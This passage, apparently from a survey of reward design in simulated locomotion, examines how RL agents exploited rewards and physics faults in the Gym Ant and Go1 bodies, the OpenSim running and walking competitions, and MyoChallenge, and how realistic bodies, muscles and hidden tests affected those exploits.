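- the collision shapes, often simple boxes, spheres and capsules, that the engine uses to calculate contact in place of the robot's detailed surface.

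The curators call the models "high-quality", but that doesn't establish how closely each one matches its robot. Checking this requires sending the same commands to the robot and the simulation and comparing the movements. *Modelling Generalized Forces with Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2019) did this for a real robot following a series of target positions. MuJoCo's default motor model had two parameters, gain and damping. Fitting these to the recorded movements improved on the default simulation, and a model that added learned correction forces matched the recordings better still. A file can therefore have the right masses and joint ranges and still misrepresent the motors.

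### The Ant compared with robots people can build

The default Ant is about 75 centimetres tall and weighs 0.91 kilograms. Its spherical torso is half a metre across and weighs 327 grams. The torso's density is therefore about 5 kilograms per cubic metre, which is about four times that of air and much lower than that of ordinary packing foam.

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical robot modelled on the Ant. They noted that a robot as large as the simulated Ant could hardly be as light if it were made from conventional materials. Their robot weighs 1.2 kilograms, more than the simulated Ant, although its torso is 15 centimetres across, less than a third of the simulated Ant's width. Enlarged to that width at the same density, it would weigh about 44 kilograms.

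The simulated Ant is also very strong. Each motor multiplies its action, which ranges from −1 to 1, by a fixed factor called the gear. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) lists a gear of 150 for the ankle motors, so their maximum torque is 150 newton-metres. The lower leg is 0.56 metres long, so one leg can press its foot against the ground with about 270 newtons, or 30 times the Ant's weight.

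The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot in Menagerie, is much weaker for its size. It weighs about 12 kilograms, and its knee motors produce up to about 36 newton-metres. Its lower legs are about 21 centimetres long, so a foot can push with a force of roughly one and a half times the robot's weight. The table compares the default Ant with the Go1 setup from a Farama Foundation tutorial.

| Quantity | Default Ant | Go1 |
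|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.91 kg | about 12 kg |
| Powered joints | 8 | 12 |
| Largest knee or ankle torque | 150 N·m | about 36 N·m |
| Simulation time step | 0.01 s | 0.002 s |
| Simulation steps per action | 5 | 25 |
| Healthy torso height | 0.2 to 1.0 m | 0.195 to 0.75 m |
| Weight on forward speed | 1 | 1 |
| Health bonus per step | 1 | 1 |
| Contact-cost weight | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Control-cost weight | 0.5 | 0.05 |

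### Loading the Go1 into the Ant task

In the Farama Foundation's step-by-step guide, *Load custom quadruped robot environments*, the user first gives the Ant task the path to the Go1's model file. This replaces the Ant's body but keeps its reward and termination condition, whose settings the user then has to adjust.

The next choice is how long each action lasts. The Go1's file uses a time step of 0.002 seconds, and the tutorial runs 25 steps per action so that each action lasts 0.05 seconds, as it does for the Ant.

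The user then sets the healthy height range. The tutorial uses 0.195 to 0.75 metres, to end the episode when the robot falls over or jumps very high. Because this rule depends only on the height of the trunk, a Go1 that crawled on its knees with its trunk above 0.195 metres would still earn the bonus.

A height range chosen for another body can make the task impossible, as *PhySA* reports for the Unitree G1. The OP3 is about half a metre tall, and the Farama Foundation's announcement gives it a range of 0.275 to 0.5 metres. With the Humanoid's default range of 1 to 2 metres, every OP3 episode would end immediately.

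Finally, the user sets the reward. The tutorial keeps the Ant's forward reward, health bonus and contact cost, but divides the control-cost weight by ten because the Go1's motors are stronger. The control cost depends on squared actions, so with the smaller weight, actions about 3.2 times as large incur the same cost.

The effect of this cost depends on the model's actuators. If an action is a torque, the cost discourages effort. If it is a target joint angle, as on the Open Ant, the same formula discourages angles far from zero, even when the robot can hold them easily.

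Despite its more realistic body, a Go1 therefore still earns 1,000 points, minus penalties, by standing still for a whole episode, as the Hopper does.

The settings also affect what a score means. The code in the announcement loads the same Go1 with the same height range and control cost, but leaves the number of simulation steps per action at the Ant's default of 5. Each action then lasts 0.01 seconds, and a full episode lasts 10 seconds instead of 50. A Go1 that trots at 1 metre per second earns about 2,000 points before costs in both versions, but it covers 10 metres in the 10-second episode and 50 in the 50-second one. Researchers who report a return for "the Go1 in Ant-v5" need to publish these settings with it.

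The agent's observations are not realistic either. In the tutorial they still include the contact forces on every part of the body, which Lupu and colleagues point out are difficult to measure on hardware. Their own robot's observation has 24 numbers, compared with the Ant's 105. A policy that relies on the extra information may walk well in simulation but be unusable on a real robot that lacks it.

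### Which exploits a realistic body prevents

Realistic limits rule out some movements. A joint range stops a knee from bending the wrong way, if the physics engine enforces it firmly. The Gym bodies also have joint ranges, but these aren't based on a real machine. A torque limit stops a heavy robot from throwing itself into the air with one push. Torque limits only restrict movement realistically if the robot's inertia is also realistic, because the same torque accelerates a heavy leg less than a light one.

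These limits also restrict fast vibration, which Sims's creatures used to build up numerical errors. To swing a leg back and forth f times a second through an angle of A radians to each side, a motor needs a peak torque of

I × A × (2πf)²

where I is the leg's inertia about the joint. This leaves out gravity and friction. Suppose I is 0.05 kilogram square metres and A is 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. Ten swings a second take about 20 newton-metres, and 20 swings take about 79. A motor limited to 24 newton-metres can do the first but not the second. It can still manage 20 swings a second if it reduces the angle to 0.03 radians, less than 2 degrees. Torque limits thus rule out large, fast vibrations but leave small ones available.

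The length of an action also limits how fast a vibration the agent can command, because each back-and-forth takes at least two actions. With actions of 0.05 seconds, it can command at most 10 vibrations a second, but with the announcement's shorter actions it can command up to 50.

Lupu and colleagues met a related problem when simulating the Open Ant, even though they had based the simulated body on their real robot and given it realistic masses and torque limits. The simulated robot slid when its motors moved back and forth rapidly, so they changed the softness of the contacts to stop it. They also gave the motors a time constant of 0.12 seconds, which makes them respond gradually. If such a motor behaves as a simple lag, it reproduces about 80% of a movement that repeats once a second but only about 13% of one that repeats ten times a second, which preserves most of a walking motion and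 removes most of a rapid vibration.

An earlier physical version of the Ant gives more direct evidence that a more realistic body does not repair a fault in the physics engine. In *RealAnt*, Boney, Sainio and colleagues (2020) built a robot from about €350 of parts and simulated it in both MuJoCo and PyBullet, another engine. They gave the simulated bodies the real robot's dimensions and added noise and a 0.1-second delay to the observations. The learning algorithms still exploited instabilities in PyBullet, so the researchers used it only for the walking task. They found MuJoCo more stable.

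Contact errors also persist in tasks built on the stylised Ant. In *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, the GitHub user abagaria reported that an ant in a maze sometimes went through the walls. This was rare at first, but the agent earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and it learned to pass through the walls more and more reliably. Nobody has shown that using a heavier robot with weaker motors would prevent this, though such a robot might hit the walls less violently.

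### Evidence from real robots

Researchers could test directly whether realism reduces exploits by training the same algorithms on a stylised body and a realistic one, with the same engine and comparable rewards, and counting the unphysical gaits. No published study seems to have done this, so the case for realistic bodies rests on mechanics and on robots that people have built.

Tests on hardware provide some of that evidence. Policies that Lupu and colleagues trained in simulation also worked on their physical robot, where a gait that depended entirely on a numerical error would have failed.

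*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) describes a weaker test. The experimenters trained policies on the simulated Ant, then built a small robot with similar proportions to replay the recorded joint movements. The test shows that a real robot can follow those joint angles, but not that the policy would keep it upright, because a replay does not respond when a foot slips.

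The Open Ant can also learn without a simulator, which leaves no simulation errors to exploit. Two quite different algorithms learned to walk on the physical robot in about an hour. However, Lupu and colleagues also changed the Ant's reward. They rewarded only progress in a chosen direction, and reversed that direction when the robot got far enough from the centre of its arena. Standing still or rocking back and forth therefore earned nothing overall. Their success could come from the realistic body, the better reward, or both.

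## The OpenSim running and walking competitions, 2017 to 2019

Bioengineers at Stanford University tried to make simulated bodies more realistic by replacing the motors with muscles. From 2017 to 2019 they ran three competitions at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which teams trained a simulated human to run or walk. The competitions used OpenSim, which biomechanics researchers use to study human movement, with a physics engine called Simbody. Hundreds of teams searched for high scores each year, so the competitions tested the rewards much harder than the organisers could have alone.

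### How a simulated muscle produces force

In the Gym tasks, a motor delivers the requested torque at once. A muscle's force depends on its length, its velocity and its activation, which is how strongly it is contracting. Kidziński and colleagues give the formula as

F = F_max × (a × f_active(l) × f_velocity(v) + f_passive(l))

F_max is the greatest active force the muscle can produce at constant length. In the 2017 model it ranged from 557 to 9,594 newtons. The activation a lies between 0 and 1. f_active is largest at a middle length l and falls when the muscle is much shorter or longer. f_velocity is 1 when the length is constant, lower when the muscle is shortening and higher when it is lengthening. The last term, f_passive, is the pull of a stretched muscle, which exists even when the activation is 0.

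A half-activated muscle with an F_max of 3,000 newtons pulls with 1,500 newtons when held at its best length. If its length lowers f_active to 0.6 and it is shortening fast enough to lower f_velocity to 0.5, the force drops to 450 newtons. Full activation would raise this only to 900 newtons. An agent therefore can't keep accelerating a fast-swinging leg the way it could with an ideal motor.

The agent also has no direct control over activation. It sets the excitation u, which represents the nerve signal, and the activation follows with a delay. In its simplest form, this delay is

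da/dt = (u − a) / τ

where τ is a time constant. If τ were 0.04 seconds, the activation would cover 22% of the gap to its new value in the first hundredth of a second and 63% in four hundredths. OpenSim accepted 100 commands a second, so the fastest excitation an agent could send was one that rose and fell 50 times a second. With this τ, the activation would follow only about 12% of that swing. Muscles thus suppress rapid vibration in the same way as the Open Ant's slow motors.

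Muscles pull on the bones through elastic tendons but can't push, so a joint needs muscles on both sides. The 2017 body had nine muscles in each leg, and it moved only in a vertical plane. The head, torso and pelvis formed one rigid piece. Ligaments, modelled as springs at the hips, knees and ankles, resisted only when a joint bent or straightened too far.

The organisers conjectured that reinforcement learning "would yield more realistic results with biologically accurate models and actuators". The muscle model rules out some unrealistic movements, particularly those that need instant or superhuman torques. But it still allows many gaits that people are strong enough to use but normally don't, such as hopping everywhere on one leg.

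### Learning to Run and its misplaced decimal point

The 2017 competition, Learning to Run, attracted 442 teams, which submitted 2,154 controllers. Each controller had ten simulated seconds to run as far as it could over a course of soft balls fixed to the ground. Some courses also weakened the psoas, a muscle that swings the leg forward. The run ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres. The score was

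X(T) − λ × ∫ √L(t) dt

where X(T) is the distance in metres that the pelvis had travelled by the end of the run. L(t) is the sum of the squared ligament forces at time t, so if one ligament pulls with 3,000 newtons and another with 4,000, √L is 5,000 newtons. The organisers included this penalty because people usually move in ways that protect their joints. The weight λ decides how much it matters. It was 10⁻⁷, and Kidziński and colleagues admit that an initial mistake had left it lower than they intended.

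If a runner strained its ligaments enough to keep √L at 10,000 newtons for the whole ten seconds, more than the strongest muscle in the model can actively produce at constant length, the integral would be 100,000. Multiplying by 10⁻⁷ gives a penalty of 0.01, equivalent to one centimetre of running. This would have lowered the competition's best score, 45.97, by about 0.02%. To lose a metre, the runner would need an average √L of a million newtons, roughly the weight of 100 tonnes.

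In practice, the score was therefore the distance. *Our NIPS 2017 Learning to Run Approach* (2017), by the team that finished 22nd, defines the final score as the number of metres the pelvis moved and leaves out the ligaments.

This was a fault in the reward. The simulated ligaments still pulled on the joints when a knee bent too far, which somewhat discouraged extreme angles, but straining its joints barely lowered a runner's score.

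### Hops, stiff legs and standing still

In *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), eight teams describe their methods and some of the gaits they saw in training. One team reported kangaroo hops and a runner that kept one leg straight. Both gaits are possible without a fault in the physics, because human muscles can push off with both feet at once or hold a knee straight. The reward gave no points for alternating the legs or bending the knees.

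Another team's runner stepped on an obstacle. This is harder to call an exploit, since the obstacles were soft balls, the rules did not forbid touching them, and a person on rough ground might do the same. Stepping on a ball also risked a fall, because it pushed back harder the further a foot sank into it.

A third case resembles the Hopper, which could earn a thousand points by standing still. The official score gave nothing for staying upright, so a motionless body scored 0. One team added its own survival bonus of 0.01 per step during training, and its agent learned to stand still and collect it. The bonus comes to 10 points over 1,000 steps, so if the rest of the team's reward counted metres, standing still was worth as much as running ten metres and falling at the end. The organisers had avoided this fault, and the team reintroduced it while trying to make learning easier. The bonus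 could not raise the team's official score, because the organisers' server calculated that score without it.

### Comparison with human runners

The organisers also checked how human the gaits were, which the scores could not measure. They ran the submitted controllers on flat ground with no weakened muscles and kept only the last five seconds, when the runners had settled into a rhythm. They divided each run into gait cycles, each lasting from one landing of a foot to its next, and averaged the cycles. They compared the resulting hip, knee and ankle angles with those of 20 people running at 4 metres per second.

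The broad pattern was similar in the five controllers that scored over 40 and in lower-ranked groups. The joints straightened during the first 40% of the cycle to push off the ground, then bent for the rest of it to lift the leg.

The simulated hips moved through a wider range than human hips. The knees were too bent when the foot landed, and they reached their greatest bend about 80% of the way through the gait cycle, compared with 65% in people. Kidziński and colleagues suggest that the hips moved too much partly because the flat model's legs could not swing outwards, so the hip had to bend further for the foot to clear the ground. Speed may also have contributed, since the top score corresponds to an average of 4.6 metres per second, including the start from rest.

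These results weakly support the organisers' conjecture. They show that muscle-driven runners can produce roughly human joint movements, but the organisers did not train a motor-driven version of the same body with the same reward, so the resemblance could come from the muscles, the skeleton's proportions or the demand for speed. Averaging over gait cycles also hides any differences between strides.

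### AI for Prosthetics: 8,400 points for standing still

The second competition, in 2018, attracted 425 teams. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong et al., 2019) describes its rules and collects reports from thirteen of the teams. The body could now move in three dimensions. A prosthesis replaced the right lower leg, which removed three muscles. The hips could now move sideways, which required four more, for a total of 19.

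In the first round, the body had to move forward at 3 metres per second, and the reward for each step was 9 − (v − 3)². A body that stood still earned 9 − 9, or nothing. In the second round, the organisers commanded a velocity that began at 1.25 metres per second and changed in speed and direction about three times per run. The reward for each step was

10 − (v_x − w_x)² − (v_z − w_z)² − 0.001 × Σ aᵢ²

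where v is the actual velocity of the pelvis, w is the commanded velocity, x and z are the two horizontal directions, and aᵢ is the activation of muscle i. A run lasted 1,000 steps unless the pelvis fell below 0.6 metres, so the maximum was 10,000.

The final term penalizes muscle effort, measured as the sum of squared activations. Biomechanics researchers often use this measure, and people tend to walk in ways that need little effort. But with all 19 muscles fully activated, the sum is 19 and the penalty is 0.019 per step, or 19 points in a full run, which is 0.19% of the maximum score. A constant speed error of 0.14 metres per second loses about as many points, so an agent had far more to gain from following the commanded velocity than from relaxing its muscles.

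The larger problem was the 10 points awarded per step. If the command stays at 1.25 metres per second, a body that stands still loses only 1.25², or about 1.56 points, per step. It earns about 8,440 points in a full run, more than the 8,000 earned by a body that walks perfectly for eight seconds and then falls.

Several teams changed their training rewards after finding that their agents had learned to stand still. The table shows the points an agent gets per step for standing still under three of these rewards when the commanded speed is 1.25 metres per second, excluding the effort penalty and any extra penalties.

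| Reward used in training | Standing still | Perfect walking |
|---|---|---|
| Official second-round reward | 8.4 | 10 |
| Mattias Ljungström (4th place): velocity penalty multiplied by 8, capped at 12 | −2 | 10 |
| Aditya Bhatt (8th place): 10 divided by 1 plus the squared velocity error | 3.9 | 10 |
| Jeremy Watson (no final entry): base reward cut from 10 to 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The final scores were also bunched close to the maximum, with 9,981 points for first place and 9,809 for tenth. Much of the difference between weaker controllers came from how often they fell. A team from JetBrains Research tested successive versions of its method on 100 random trials. A version that fell in 36% of them averaged 8,355 points, one that fell in 21% averaged 9,098, and one that fell in 2% averaged 9,847.

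### Crab walks and changes of speed

The winners, a team from Baidu, found that slow walking had many local optima. When they trained agents from scratch to walk at a fixed low speed, the agents walked sideways like crabs, moved with a bumping gait or dragged a leg. None of these gaits looked natural, but they all earned almost the same reward.

The gaits differed in stability. They worked at a steady speed, but the body often fell when the commanded velocity changed. A fifth-placed team from the Alibaba Group similarly found that "scissor legs", a gait in which the legs crossed, became very fragile when the commanded direction changed substantially. Changing the command therefore penalised some odd gaits that the reward alone would have accepted.

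The Baidu team solved the problem by first training the body to run as fast as possible, which produced a fairly natural gait at more than 4 metres per second. It then lowered the target speed in five stages to 1.25 metres per second, starting each stage from the previous policy, and finally trained on changing commands. In a comparison with three runs of each method, this approach scored higher and produced a more natural walk than training from scratch, which led to crab-like walking.

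The team could not fully explain why fast running helped. *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation* (Song, Kidziński and colleagues, 2021) offers a plausible reason. A body can walk slowly in many ways, some of them strange, but it can run very fast in only a few, all close to human sprinting. An agent that learns to sprint first would therefore start near a natural walk.

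Realistic actuators were not enough to produce a realistic gait. In the Baidu comparison, the same muscle-driven body learned a crab walk or a natural walk depending on the order of training. This is stronger evidence about muscles than the joint angles from 2017.

Changing the commanded velocity did not eliminate strange gaits either. NNAISENSE, a Swiss AI company, came second with 9,950 points and described two policies. The "Dancer" set off forwards, turned round in its first few steps and walked backwards for the rest of the run. The "Jumper" hopped on its healthy leg throughout and used the prosthetic leg for balance. Both handled the velocity changes well.

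| Policy | Average score | Lost to velocity errors | Lost to muscle effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | 9,954.5 | 38.5 | 6.9 |
| Jumper | 9,949.0 | 45.2 | 5.8 |

The effort cost was small, and slightly lower for the one-legged Jumper than for the Dancer. A larger weight on it might therefore have favoured the Jumper, though training might also have produced a different gait. NNAISENSE blamed the reward for the peculiar gaits and pointed out that people aren't rewarded for keeping a constant speed. Lance Rane of Imperial College London, who came seventh, noted that a person's pelvis speeds up and slows down within each step, so the official reward slightly penalised normal walking.

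Rane used recordings of a person walking to guide early training. His agents walked naturally and needed about 100 hours of processor time, compared with 130,000 for NNAISENSE. They scored 9,853, about 100 points less than the backward walker. The winner's gait was also natural and scored higher than both, so the leaderboard did not rank the gaits by naturalness.

### Legs that pass through each other

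Some of the loopholes that teams reported in 2018 came from the simulation rather than the reward. The body model had no collision detection between its legs, so one could pass through the other. Adding contact shapes to the legs would have fixed this directly, but contestants could not change the official model, so they added penalty terms to their training rewards.

The third-placed team, led by Sergey Kolesnikov, added a penalty that applied only when the legs crossed, computed from the positions of the head, pelvis and feet, and reported that this prevented crossing. Watson penalised thighs that angled towards the opposite leg, but his agent kept crossing its legs. A penalty must outweigh what the agent gains from the forbidden movement, whereas a working contact shape blocks the movement whatever the reward.

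Watson's agent also exceeded the muscle limits. His learning program initially put no bounds on its actions, so the agent sent muscle signals above the permitted maximum of 1. In the muscle formula, an activation of 2 doubles the active force, so these signals in effect made the agent's muscles stronger. It scored 9,790 and was briefly in the top ten. When Watson restricted the signals to the permitted range, the agent trained poorly, and he did not make a final submission.

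The effort penalty was too weak to discourage this. Keeping all 19 muscles at an activation of 2 for the whole run would have lost only 76 points. The muscle formula was sound for activations between 0 and 1, but the evaluation wrongly accepted values outside that range. Clipping every signal before the simulation used it would have fixed this.

### Learn to Move: rewards for footsteps and targets

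The third competition, Learn to Move, had 323 teams in 2019. The body had two natural legs and 22 muscles. The agent received a map of target velocities that led it to one location and then to another, and it had to stop and stand for a few seconds at each. A full run lasted 25 seconds, or 2,500 time steps.

The first-round reward consisted of a bonus for staying up and a reward for each footstep. In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, the GitHub user luckeciano warned that an agent could exploit it without walking. In one test, a body made a single long footstep on the spot, earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to effort and velocity errors. *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward*, by another contestant, lists constant muscle signals that keep the body standing and earn about 60 points without using any observations. The contestant found the values by hand in about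 an hour.

The organisers invited discussion on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, before they settled the reward for the second round. As Song and colleagues give it, the final version had three parts:

- 0.1 points for every simulation step without a fall, for a maximum of 250;
- for each footstep, 10 × its duration − 3 × the velocity cost − the effort cost, for a maximum of 250 over the run;
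- 500 points for reaching each of the two target locations and staying there.

The velocity cost adds up the velocity error over each footstep, then takes the size of the total. If the body moves 0.5 metres per second too fast for half a footstep and equally too slow for the other half, the errors cancel and the cost is zero. This removes the penalty Rane had noticed on natural changes in speed. However, errors that would not cancel over several short footsteps can cancel within one very long one, so the rule still leaves some room for odd timing.

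The effort penalty is the sum of the squared muscle activations over time. Fully activating all 22 muscles for 25 seconds would lose 550 points, more than a third of the 1,500-point maximum. The table compares the three scoring rules. The values for standing still leave out effort and assume a commanded speed of 1.25 metres per second in 2018 and 2019. The 2019 value counts the whole run as one footstep.

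| Competition | Largest possible effort or ligament cost | Standing still | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | No fixed limit; 0.01 for 10,000 newtons throughout | 0 | 45.97 |
| 2018, round 2 | 19 of 10,000 | about 8,440 | 9,981 |
| 2019, round 2 | 550 of 1,500 | about 410 | 1,490 |

Standing still therefore earned about 27% of the maximum in 2019, down from 84% in 2018. Most of the drop came from the two target bonuses. These work like success conditions within the return, because the simulated body receives each one only by reaching a target and staying there.

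According to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019*, the top three scores were 1,490.1, 1,346.9 and 1,303.7. Each score was an average over five trials with two target bonuses per trial, so each bonus added 100 points to the average. A controller that won only eight of the ten bonuses could score at most 1,300, so all three controllers reached at least nine targets, and the winner reached all ten. By the published formula, the winner lost an average of less than 10 points per trial to velocity errors and effort. Its muscles can't have worked very hard, since activating all 22 at a constant 14% would have lost it more than that.

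### How human the 2019 gaits were

Song and colleagues, who include the organisers, assessed the leading solutions in 2021. The winning controller came from the same Baidu group as in 2018 and again began with fast running. It turned to face the target and then walked forward with a gait that Song and colleagues call relatively natural. It could turn 180 degrees in a single step, although the model had no joint that let the torso twist relative to the legs. Song and colleagues believe nobody had previously shown such rapid turns with this kind of muscle-driven body.

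The second- and third-placed controllers looked less human. They turned only gradually towards the target and often side-stepped. Even the winner's gait was less like human walking than that of some earlier models, which researchers had designed around known reflexes or optimised for steady walking. Song and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the competition controllers also had to handle starting, turning, stopping and a range of speeds. They also note that agents trained by gradual improvement often settle in local optima, even when a natural gait would be more efficient.

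The larger effort penalty may have helped the winner, but its effect can't be isolated from the competition results. The organisers changed the body, the commands and most of the reward at the same time, and the winning team kept its running-first method from the previous year. Later researchers tuned the effort penalty separately.

The organisers had also hoped for controllers that would help explain how people move. They supplied recordings of human walking and running, along with a reflex-based controller, and offered a prize for new biomechanical ideas. None of the top three teams used the recordings in training, and AIcrowd lists no winner for the prize.

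### Hidden tests and overfitting

A controller overfits when its designers tune it so closely to particular test cases that it does worse on others. In the first stage of Learning to Run, all contestants faced the same three courses. Their programs ran on their own computers, received observations from the organisers' server and sent back muscle signals. This setup kept contestants from altering gravity or the obstacles, but they could learn about the three courses by submitting repeatedly.

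The organisers therefore held a play-off for teams that had scored at least 15 points. Each team could submit its controller up to three times, as a self-contained program that ran on the organisers' machine. The test used new courses with ten balls, instead of the three in practice, and averaged the scores from ten simulations. The top three controllers scored consistently across these runs. Hidden obstacles also discouraged contestants from replaying a recorded run, because muscle signals timed for one course would probably trip the body on another.

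The 2018 results show both the value and the limits of this defence. Bhatt's controller averaged 9,912 in his own tests, apart from rare difficult commands that made it fall. One of the ten official trials contained such a command, and his score dropped to 9,852. Another team noticed that its controller always fell in one particular official trial, after about 800 steps. The team limited the difference between the velocity command passed to the agent and the body's current velocity, and gained nearly 1,500 points. It never saw the trial's settings, but it had learned from repeated scoring where its controller was weak. Seven of the top ten teams made ten entries each. A final ranking on new trials would have prevented teams from using earlier scores in this way.

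In 2019, small differences between practice and evaluation were enough to make some controllers fail. In *Questions about evaluation set up*, an organiser told luisenp that the official trials used different velocity maps and slightly different starting states for the muscles. One submitted controller fell after 0.52 seconds. The contestant Zubkov reported that a controller that averaged 140 to 150 points in practice scored only about 20 on the server, and blamed the different starting state.

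Hidden tests address faults in the evaluation, but they can't correct a reward that doesn't distinguish between two gaits. The backward-walking Dancer did as well on NNAISENSE's hidden trials as in its practice runs.

### The cost of an accurate simulator

OpenSim offered some protection against numerical exploits because its integrator, the part of the engine that advances the motion, adjusts its own time step. An organiser explains in *environment slowing down* that the integrator takes smaller steps when forces change suddenly, for example when a foot sinks quickly into the ground or a joint bends too far. A fixed time step is most likely to produce large errors at these moments.

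The smaller steps made training very slow. Ljungström reported in 2018 that a single simulation step took from a tenth of a second to 20 minutes. Many contestants therefore lowered the integrator's accuracy early in training and restored it later. The organiser warned that setting it too low could cause problems. Watson also replaced the integrator with Euler's method, the simple rule that adds energy to a frictionless spring. Bhatt recognised that lower precision could distort his training data but saw no significant harm. The official server gave some protection too, since a gait that depended on a contestant's less accurate settings would probably have failed there.

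*OstrichRL* (2021), which presents a simulated ostrich with muscles, criticises OpenSim as too slow for standard deep reinforcement learning methods, which often need millions or billions of simulation steps. It also calls the 2019 body simplistic because it had no arms and only its legs had muscles. The criticism of speed applies to OpenSim's engine rather than to muscle simulation in general, and later benchmarks simulated muscles in the faster MuJoCo.

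## MyoSuite and MyoChallenge: success first, muscle effort second

The OpenSim competitions simulated muscles realistically, but so slowly that a single step could take minutes. MyoSuite, a collection of muscle-driven bodies and tasks in MuJoCo, removed much of that delay. Its developers, mainly from Meta AI and the University of Twente, released it in 2022 and built a yearly NeurIPS competition, MyoChallenge, around it. The OpenSim organisers subtracted an effort penalty from the return, while the MyoChallenge organisers rank controllers by how well they complete the task and use muscle effort only to separate entries that are tied or close.

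### Converting OpenSim bodies to MuJoCo

For *MyoSuite*, Caggiano, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from OpenSim models that biomechanics researchers already used. They copied the bones and muscle attachment points, then adjusted each muscle's path until its moment arm matched the original. The moment arm is the distance between a joint's axis and the muscle's line of pull, so it determines how much torque a given force produces. Finally, they tuned the muscle parameters until the forces matched too.

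The copies closely matched the OpenSim models. Moment arms differed by about 0.04% for the elbow and 0.38% for the hand, and muscle forces by 2.2% and 4.1% of their peak values. These figures don't measure how well the copies match human bodies, and the OpenSim models rest on sparse measurements from cadavers, as Caggiano and colleagues acknowledge.

The MuJoCo versions ran 70 to 4,000 times faster than the OpenSim versions, and the advantage grew with the number of muscles. When the developers repeatedly duplicated the elbow's six muscles, OpenSim's computing time rose exponentially and MuJoCo's did not.

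MuJoCo also handles contact more fully than OpenSim, so a simulated hand can turn a key or roll two balls around its palm. In the 2018 OpenSim competition, one leg could pass through the other. MuJoCo can prevent this if the designer gives each body part a contact shape. However, MuJoCo uses a fixed time step, so it lacks the protection of OpenSim's self-adjusting one.

### Tendons that do not stretch

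Most of MyoSuite's extra speed over OpenSim comes from a simpler muscle model. Muscle force still depends on activation, length and velocity, as in OpenSim, but Caggiano and colleagues note that MuJoCo treats tendons as infinitely stiff. Real tendons stretch under load and return some of the stored energy when they recoil.

A stiff tendon also makes the muscle change length more. If a bending ankle lengthens the calf muscle and its tendon by 2 centimetres in total, and the tendon stretches by 1.5 centimetres, the muscle lengthens by only 0.5 centimetres. With a stiff tendon, the muscle has to lengthen by the full 2 centimetres and shorten by the same amount when the foot pushes off. Muscles produce less force when they shorten quickly, so the simulated calf may need more activation for the same push.

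Stiff tendons are an unusual fault in the body model because they take away an advantage that people have, so they don't open an obvious exploit. By contrast, the Gym Ant's motors are too strong for its weight, which allows movements that no real machine could make. Stiff tendons could still lead an agent away from a natural, springy run, because running that way takes more effort for the simulated body than it would for a person.

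### MyoLeg and its walking task

The 2022 paper covered only a finger, an elbow and a hand. The two-legged body, MyoLeg, came later. It has 40 muscles per leg, compared with 11 per leg in the 2019 OpenSim body, and is based on an established OpenSim model of human walking. The upper body is a single rigid mass in the basic version.

According to MyoSuite's *Models and Tasks*, the objective of the walking task is to reach a target forward velocity, with no sideways movement, while moving the hips periodically. Harder versions add rough ground, hills or stairs.

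Unlike a reward for velocity alone, the hip condition gives an agent a reason to swing its legs rhythmically. It addresses the sort of problem the Baidu team had in 2018, when crab walks and dragged legs earned almost as much reward as a normal gait. But it covers only the hips, and the stated objective doesn't include muscle effort, so a gait with the right speed and hip rhythm could still have strange knee movements or needlessly tense muscles.

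### Chase tag and a prosthetic leg

The first MyoChallenge, in 2022, involved only a hand. The 2023 competition added a locomotion track in which MyoLeg had to chase an opponent around an arena 12 metres square. Massimo Sartori, one of the organisers, summarised the rule as "The fastest player wins" in the University of Twente's *UT researchers seek the digital brain that plays the best game*. A moving opponent makes it hard to succeed by replaying one memorised run, and the body also has to turn without falling. But judging by speed gives a natural gait no advantage over an odd one that is equally fast.

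In the 2024 challenge, the simulated body was missing one leg above the knee and wore a motorised prosthesis. The agent controlled the 54 remaining muscles, while a small program with four settings for the phases of a step set the prosthesis's torques. Contestants could tune that program and switch between versions of it during a run. The agent couldn't observe the prosthetic joints, only the force where the prosthesis met the thigh, much as an amputee has to judge the position of an artificial leg from pressure on the stump. *MyoChallenge 2024* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50 teams took part across this track and one for arms, and that the best methods beat the organisers' baseline by a factor of ten.

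MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge-2024 Documentations* required a controller to walk at least 20 metres without falling before it could enter the ranking. The practice course was 100 metres long and its first 20 metres were flat, so a controller that fell at the first obstacle could still qualify if the final course had the same layout. The organisers then ranked controllers by these criteria, using each one only to break a tie in those above it:

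1. average distance travelled;
2. average time to finish;
3. "pain", measured as the average torque from joints bent or straightened too far;
4. total muscle activation.

Pain and activation measure different things. A body that locks its knee against the joint's limit can hold itself up with little muscle force, which lowers its effort but increases its pain. Scoring effort alone would reward locking the knee, so it was sensible to include both measures.

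However, neither tie-breaker was likely to affect the result. An average distance over several trials can take almost any value, so two controllers would rarely tie unless both finished the course every time. Even then, pain would count only if their average times also matched. A controller that travelled one centimetre further on average than its rival would rank higher even if it overextended its knees at every step.

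### The 2025 rule: close is enough

The organisers changed the tie-breaker in 2025. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *MyoChallenge 2025* that the first measure was now a success rate. In the second and final phase, the organisers used muscle effort to re-rank teams whose success rates were within 10% of each other, with the lowest effort first, so effort could decide places without an exact tie.

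The competition attracted 69 teams, which made 562 submissions. In the soccer track, an armless body with 290 muscles, 80 in the legs and 210 in the torso, had to walk up to a ball and score a penalty. In the table tennis track, a torso and right arm with 273 muscles had to pick up a paddle and return a ball. This body had no working legs, so two motors slid its pelvis around behind the table.

Both tasks had a yes-or-no success condition. A penalty kick counted if the whole ball entered the net within the time limit. A table tennis return counted if the paddle struck the ball exactly once and sent it directly to the opponent's side. The environment ended a trial if the agent hit the ball twice or let it bounce twice on its own side, so the agent couldn't keep bouncing the ball on its paddle while waiting for a good shot.

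Unlike the scoring in the last two OpenSim competitions, these conditions give no credit for staying upright, so a motionless body would score 0%. But an untrained agent also scores 0%, with no indication of what to improve, so contestants had to design their own training rewards.

### How effort decided the table tennis places

The table gives the final results for table tennis. Effort is the average of the squared muscle activations.

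| Place | Team | Success rate | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ActingAI | 64% | 0.1306 |
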